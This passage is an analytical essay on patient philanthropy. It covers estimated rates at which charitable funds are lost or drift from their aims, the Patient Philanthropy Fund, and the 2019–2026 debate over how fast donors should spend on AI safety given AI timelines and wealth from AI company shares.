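The argument so far depends on the yearly chance of losing the fund, and the evidence about it is poor. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* first considers expropriation. Of 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018, only Russia and China seized private assets nationwide, a rate of about 0.07% a year. The market-weighted rate is lower, at 0.05%, and doubling it to allow for seizures aimed at particular owners gives 0.1%. The sample omits smaller countries such as Cuba, but a fund can reduce its risk by spreading its assets across several countries.

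Value drift is probably the larger danger. Trammell took what he called a cursory look at foundations from the past thousand years whose founders had clear aims and intended the foundations to last. He tentatively estimated the combined rate of expropriation and value drift at 0.5% a year.

Individual donors are much less reliable. In a 2018 survey, 40% of people who had signed Giving What We Can's pledge did not report keeping it, though some may have given without reporting it. Another analysis of surveys found that about 60% of people in effective altruism were still involved after four or five years, and one person's poll of their contacts found that 45% were still involved after five. These figures suggest that roughly 10% or more drop out each year. The Giving Pledge figures are not comparable, because most of those billionaires have not renounced their promises and could still fulfil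 them.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, was more optimistic about a well-designed fund in its *Investing to give report* (2020). It thought legal rules could remove most of the risk, for instance by requiring the fund to spend on charity and separating its assets from those of its parent. Early in the research, the project leader guessed 2% a year for value drift. The upper limit for outright loss was 4%, roughly the share of American nonprofits that close each year.

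The next table applies these rates to the earlier example, in which waiting a century multiplies the good done by 7.4 if nothing goes wrong.

| Yearly risk | Basis for the figure | Chance of lasting 100 years | Good done, relative to giving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Expropriation only | 90% | 6.7 |
| 0.5% | Foundations built to last | 61% | 4.5 |
| 2% | Value drift, committed donor | 14% | 1.0 |
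| 4% | Closure of American nonprofits | 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | Individuals dropping out | under 0.01% | 0.0003 |

The lower rows somewhat understate the value of waiting, since money that drifts from its purpose often still does some good, as Franklin's did in Philadelphia. Uncertainty about the rate also favours waiting, because a drop in the risk raises the multiple by more than an equal rise reduces it. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 4%, the expected multiple is 2.3, whereas a known risk of 2.25% would give 0.8.

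The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks the historical record of such funds is far worse. He argues that nearly all temples, monasteries and clan trusts were supposed to last for ever, and that most have gone. Islamic law required charitable endowments, known as waqfs, to be permanent, but large numbers of them failed. Trammell replied that some of the lost institutions may not have been meant to last, and that their failures were not independent. Suppose conquerors arrive with a probability of 0.5% a year and seize every waqf in the region. Each waqf then has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. But if a billion small waqfs all fell to the same army, an observer who treated these as separate failures might wrongly put the chance at less than one in a billion.

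Trammell is right that a thousand endowments lost in one conquest are closer to one observation than to a thousand. This makes the historical rate of loss harder to estimate, but it does not show that the rate was low, and a new fund would face the same wars and revolutions as the funds around it. Gwern also argued that a fund becomes a more tempting target as it grows, which would hurt Trammell's longest plans most, since they require the fund to become enormous. The legal fights over Thellusson's and Holdeen's trusts support this argument.

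Gwern's other example is the estate of the American timber baron Wellington R. Burt. Trustees invested it for almost a century, during which the United States grew rich, and turned the equivalent of about $400 million into $100 million. That is a real loss of about 1.5% a year, and the only explanations are minor payouts and legal defeats, not war. Franklin's Boston fund gained nearly 3% a year over its two centuries. A donor who assumes they will earn the average return on shares is also assuming that future trustees will buy shares and keep costs down.

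### Learning and investment-like giving

These dangers matter much less over ten years than over a century. A 2% yearly risk removes 18% of the expected value in a decade but 86% in a century. When Founders Pledge modeled giving $1 million now versus investing it for ten years, the persistence of funds and values had the least influence on the result.

For a donor focused on the long-term future, investing had an estimated 70% chance of doing more good than giving now. The estimated average was nine times as much good, with a 90% range from 0.1 to nearly 40 times. For helping people alive today, the chance was 50% and the average was 2.1 times, while for reducing animal suffering the figures were 60% and 4.2 times.

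Investment returns roughly double the money in a decade, before inflation, so a ninefold gain requires better giving opportunities to supply a further factor of more than four. Founders Pledge based this estimate partly on a survey of experts, many of whom saw a real chance that a decade of new knowledge would make the best donations over ten times as effective. Because the experts disagreed and the sample was limited, the average is much weaker evidence than the 70%, which depends mainly on financial returns.

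If donors wait in order to learn more, someone also has to pay for that learning. The model left out what Founders Pledge calls investment-like giving, such as donations that fund research or persuade other people to invest for charity. These donations can compound too. Suppose a group of donors plans to spend $100 million ten years from now, but spends $1 million of it on research today. The donors break even if the research makes the remaining $99 million just over 1% more effective. That threshold is low, and it does not depend on the interest rate, because both sums would have grown at the same rate.

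Funding research is much harder to justify for a lone donor with $1 million, unless others will use the findings. Likewise, spending on recruitment now beats investing only if it brings in more money for the same aims than the investment would have earned. Trammell agrees that funding research may be better than waiting. So a donor can accept nearly all of his theory and still spend a lot this year, though less of it on malaria nets or cash transfers.

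### Whether later people count as much

The theory assumes that a benefit matters equally whenever it comes. Ramsey called pure time preference, or valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, "ethically indefensible", and many philosophers agree. But Trammell has said that patient philanthropy is a bad idea if pure time preference turns out to be ethically justified, or if duties to future generations are weak enough for some other reason. In the example with r at 4%, a donor who discounts at 1% a year gains a factor of 2.7 from waiting a century, and one who discounts at 2% gains nothing.

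One defence of discounting is that people may favour nearer generations because they are more closely related to them, as parents favour their own children. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen answers some objections to this argument but finds that it has several limits. It seems to apply poorly to a donor in London choosing between a stranger in Malawi today and a stranger there in 2126, since neither is close kin. The argument is stronger for a government that spends its own citizens' taxes.

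A donor might also give priority to the worst-off people. Trammell concedes that his 279-year comparison fails on that view. If the future is richer, the worst-off people are mostly alive now, and a larger total benefit to their wealthy descendants would not make up for neglecting them.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge set up a fund based on the theory in October 2021. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes it as a special trust inside Founders Pledge's British charity, with $1 million from its first supporters and the aim of safeguarding the long-term future. Founders Pledge lists Trammell as a member of the management committee, which decides when to spend. Giving What We Can's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* compares the fund to an emergency fund.

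According to the fund's donation page, *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the managers plan to give away less than 1% of the money each year until an exceptional opportunity arises. These small grants are partly for practice. With ρ at 0.5% and r at 5%, a payout below 1% is right for a lone funder only if η is below about 1.13. But other funders of the same causes are larger, and if they are less patient, the funding game supports giving even less for now.

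Founders Pledge intends to make the fund an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. It chose $10 million partly because a fund of that size can start to invest in private companies. Growing from $1 million to $10 million in ten years requires growth of about 26% a year. At a 5% annual return, $1 million would grow to only $1.6 million, so the fund's independence depends mostly on new donations.

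The launch came during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Inside Philanthropy (2021) called it "jarring" to see a project dedicated to "spending essentially nothing at all for a long, long time" when many critics wanted the rich to give faster. Wiblin and colleagues reported that Trammell had considered the pandemic in 2020 and thought it was probably not the moment to spend, because most of the damage would come within a few years and governments and impatient donors would pay to limit it. He thought patient donors should save their money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to prepare the world for the next pandemic.

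## When to spend on AI safety: the debate from 2019 to 2026

Many donors fund AI safety, which is work to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. They expect the arrival of advanced AI to be the kind of crisis that Trammell wanted patient donors to save for, and the kind of dangerous time for which Hanson made an exception. They disagree about whether to spend before it arrives or during its arrival.

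### Is this the most influential time in history?

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill doubted that we are. He defined the most influential time as the date at which someone who cares about the long-run future would most want to give a like-minded person an extra unit of resources to use immediately. That choice depends on what people know as well as on their opportunities. A person in 1600 may have had great chances to shape the future but could not have recognised them, so MacAskill would have wanted them to pass their resources on to later generations.

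His main argument starts from the number of centuries there may be. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, the expected number is at least a million. Early centuries are more likely to be decisive, so he considered only the first tenth, which gives this century a starting chance of 1 in 100,000 of being the decisive one. Evidence about our own time should raise that chance, but people who lived through the Reformation or the world wars also had reason to think their time decisive. He guessed that an ordinary century has a 1% chance of producing such convincing signs, in which case they raise the chance at most 100-fold, to about 1 in 1,000. His own estimate was between 0.1% and 1%.

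MacAskill allowed that even a small chance might justify a lot of spending on present dangers. But he rated saving and recruiting more highly than did most people who shared his concern for the long run. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his later chapter on the subject likewise finds that "the case for investment remains strong".

A donor deciding when to spend only needs to compare how fast influence changes with how fast the money grows, over the years the donor can realistically wait. Influence might peak in 2400, but few funds would last until then. If influence halved over the next decade while the donor's money tripled, waiting would still do more good.

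By 2025 MacAskill had changed his mind about AI timelines, the forecasts of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. He told 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and that an intelligence explosion might soon follow, in which AI does AI research and progress becomes very fast. Since the earlier essay he had informally compared two ways of forecasting and found that people who reasoned from the details of a case had done better than those who extended broad historical trends, for instance on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He also pointed out that spending on AI can grow from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, which makes the next five to ten years unusual. He admitted that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, did not share many of his views.

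The change removed most of his reason for saving for centuries, but a donor could still gain by saving for a few years.

### Spending models and the timelines of 2026

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes an early toy model in which all AI safety donors act as one fund. Once a decade they choose how much to spend on research, without knowing how much they need or when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, will arrive. If they have done enough research by then, they can spend the remaining money on other good things. If they have not, everyone dies. The best spending rate depends on the median forecast, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived:

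- For a median ten years away, donors should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% afterwards.
- For a median of about 2050, spending should peak at 3% a year.
- For a median a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year.

These rates are low partly because the model assigns value to money left over after AGI. An earlier draft assigned that money no value, and the best plan then spent much faster, in some cases using up the whole budget. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly, which makes waiting look safer than it is.

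Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model. In it, a single funder buys research and influence over AI development, and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, so spending achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. They estimated that donors were spending at most 3% of their capital a year and concluded that the rate should be at least 5%, and in some cases 35%. The table shows their approximate best yearly rates for 2022–2030, with ranges where figures differ between parts of the paper.

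| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Spending too slowly does more harm when AGI is near. When the median forecast for AGI was 2030, the best plan did 12–39% better than spending a constant 4% a year, compared with 2–12% better when the median was 2050. Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a clear warning that lets funders spend 20% of their money in the last year before AGI. The warning improved the outcome by 56%, but it also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, so saving money for the final year did not replace early work.

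Both models came out when a median forecast of 2030 counted as a short timeline. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates, but for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel answered in April and May, so its forecasts don't reflect the rapid progress since then.

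A donor who accepts the institute's dates would use the last column of the table and spend roughly 5–15% a year. The AI Futures Project's dates fall before the first column, so the nearest rates for a donor who accepts them are 25–35%. Even 5–15% a year is faster than donors were spending in 2022.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

In July 2026 MacAskill argued that large donors should nevertheless keep most of their money for now. He made the case with Tom Davidson, a colleague at the research group Forethought, in an informal podcast episode about unfinished work, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*

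They think a donor who expects transformative AI should also expect investments to return plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because markets have not priced in this possibility. Over five years, that means growth of 58% to 151% a year. A company already worth $1.5 trillion would have to reach $150 trillion to return a hundredfold, which is more than the world now produces in a year. A hundredfold return therefore requires either a much smaller company or an economy that AI has already transformed.

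They also deny that AGI is a deadline for spending. Charities now grow slowly because good staff are hard to find, but AI that can fully replace human workers would remove that limit. A donor could then pay for huge amounts of research on biological defence, computer security or neglected parts of philosophy. Prices would shift as intellectual work became cheap, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions could find what the episode calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". On this view, donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion.

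There is an older disagreement about whether money will still be useful after AGI. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), a biologist who had pledged part of their income reasoned that by 2040 AI would have either killed everyone or left nobody in much need of help, and that both outcomes favoured giving to global health immediately. One reader replied that AI might instead make most workers redundant, leaving billions of people in need while owners of capital grew richer. Cook, who also commented, still favoured faster giving. He thought AGI would most likely lead to human extinction or loss of control, and he suspected that even a good outcome would be so unfamiliar that private capital might count for little.

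MacAskill and Davidson raised several doubts of their own. New donors might crowd out old ones, and overspending might attract people who only want the money. Value drift is another risk, which a donor could limit by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, presumably because a small gift won't fill the best existing charity's funding gap. MacAskill's broadest worry is that giving well on a large scale may require learning from real projects one after another, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

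### Crowding by new donors

Manifund, which runs a funding platform for charitable projects, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their present charitable budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought it should be 30–50%. Spread evenly over the period, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% a year and Manifund's is 9–15%. Both are well below the 25–35% in Cook and Corlouer's model for a 2030 median.

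Manifund's main objection is that other donors own AI shares too. In its example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of all the funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that new donors are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the gift will be 1% of that year's funding.

If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of a year's total does the same amount of good. The two gifts then compare as follows:

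- Giving now raises the total from $1 billion to $2 billion, which is worth ln(2/1) = 0.693.
- Waiting raises the later total from $990 billion to $1,000 billion, which is worth ln(1000/990) = 0.01005.

Giving now does about 69 times as much good as giving later, if both years matter equally. The next table varies the amount others give in the later year. It also adds a case with η at 0.5, in which an extra dollar does half as much good once a field has four times the money. A figure above 1 means giving now does more good.

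| Others' giving in the later year | Where the figure comes from | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $990 billion | Manifund's example | 69 | 2.6 |
| $370 billion | $37 billion of new giving, grown tenfold | 26 | 1.6 |
| $37 billion | A tenth of that goes to AI safety | 2.9 | 0.54 |
| $10 billion | No new donors | 1.0 | 0.32 |

The $37 billion figure comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated how much extra giving American AI companies' valuations could support each year. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, calls the estimate "napkin math". It covers every cause, so if most of the new money goes to health or animal welfare, AI safety will be far less crowded than in Manifund's example. If there are no new donors and η is 1, waiting makes no difference, because everyone's money grows at the same rate.

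Cheaper AI labour does not by itself change the logarithmic result. If every donor's dollar buys ten times as much research, the ratio of 1,000 to 990 stays the same. A patient donor would need to find enough bargains that others missed to buy 99 times as much research per dollar as everyone else. Cheap labour matters more when returns diminish more slowly. With η at 0.5, a sevenfold fall in the price of labour makes waiting the better choice even in a trillion-dollar year. Waiting also wins in the logarithmic case if the same proportional increase in funding is more than 69 times as valuable during the intelligence explosion as it is today.

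Taken literally, Manifund's example implies that the donor should spend the whole $1 billion this year, because even the last dollar would do 50 times as much good now as it would after growing tenfold. Manifund instead recommends spending 30–50% by the end of 2029, which makes sense only if good projects cannot absorb all the money this year or the later years matter more.

In AI safety, Trammell's funding game leads to the same conclusion that Manifund reached, because the largest donors may arrive late and leave the field short of money in its early years.

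Manifund's other objections concern what the money could buy. MacAskill thinks present opportunities can absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund replied that elections alone could take far more. It expected candidates and their supporters to spend $20 billion on the 2026 American elections, and argued that wise leaders would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion. That level of spending shows that politics can absorb the money, but it is little evidence of how much good an extra $1 billion would do there, especially if opponents match it. Manifund also objected to leaving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, to later AI systems with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. It wanted donors to act while people still had some control.

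Despite their different percentages, the two sides agree that money spent now can prepare for later giving. MacAskill said its best use is often to prepare for giving more, faster and more effectively at the crucial time. Manifund thinks ordinary grants already do this, because they start organisations and teach donors what works.

### Survival and the quality of the future

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in *AI #181* (August 2026). If AI goes badly, he wrote, the donor will be dead or humanity will already have lost. If it goes well, money will be plentiful and the best chances to affect the outcome will have passed. He accepted that donors might hedge between different futures.

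The risk of extinction matters less to this argument than it may seem. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out before the donor spends the money, and early spending cannot change that, waiting reduces the money's expected value by only a fifth, which a tenfold return would easily make up for. Mowshowitz's argument therefore also requires either that early money substantially reduces the danger or that later money has very little influence even if humanity survives.

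Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's reply on a discussion forum, explained there why MacAskill sees this differently. He thinks the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so reaching one of the best is worth more than preventing extinction. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future if it survives would be 10% as good as it could be. Raising the chance of survival to 81% would increase the expected value of the future by 1.25%, while raising the quality to 11% of the best possible would increase it by 10%.

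That is a good reason to fund work on the quality of the future, but it favours waiting only if donors will know more about how to improve that future once the intelligence explosion has begun. Carol N thought they might. However, a few companies or governments could settle the most important questions before donors have learned enough to act.

### Shares in AI companies as charitable wealth

Much of the new money depends on one company. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Pollard reports that the offer valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares, or about $75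 billion, into a public benefit fund. According to Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026), Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold a reported $232 billion in shares. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

These sums change quickly. Anthropic's shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), then ended the day at just over $97 (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The founders' pledge was therefore worth $150 billion at the opening and $131 billion at the close. The pledge is also voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), so charities cannot safely borrow or hire in the expectation of receiving it.

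When many donors own the same shares, each has more reason to sell than the average return suggests. Suppose the shares are equally likely to triple or to lose 80% of their value, for an average growth factor of 1.6. If nearly all AI safety money is in those shares, and the good it does grows with the logarithm of total spending, a small donor's holding does the same amount of good either way. When it triples, so does everyone else's, and an extra dollar does a third as much good. Cash keeps its value when the shares fall, and an extra dollar then does five times as much good. A donor who sold the shares and held cash would therefore do about 2.7 times as much good on average as one who kept them. A donor whose cause has few other supporters in the AI industry gets no such benefit from selling.

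Donors who hold AI shares also have a conflict of interest. Strict regulation, or a campaign to slow AI development, might reduce the value of the shares meant to fund it. These donors may therefore prefer technical research that companies welcome, even if they don't intend to protect their wealth. Mowshowitz also objects that investing in AI may speed up the problem the donor hopes to solve. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no new money, but if it pushes up the share price, the company can raise money more cheaply. Irrevocably transferring the shares to an independent foundation would weaken the donor's personal motive to protect their value, but the foundation would have the same conflict until it sold them.

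The date when employees can sell their shares also matters because organisations need time to grow. Manifund points out that a new organisation has to work out what to do, build trust among its staff and earn the confidence of outsiders. Suppose a group can usefully double its spending each year. If it starts with $2 million in 2026, it can use $16 million in 2029. If donors wait until 2029 to start it, it can use only $2 million that year, however much their shares have risen. AI labour might remove this limit for research done on computers. It would help less with physical work. A reader of Carol N's post gave the examples of building pilot factories and growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions.
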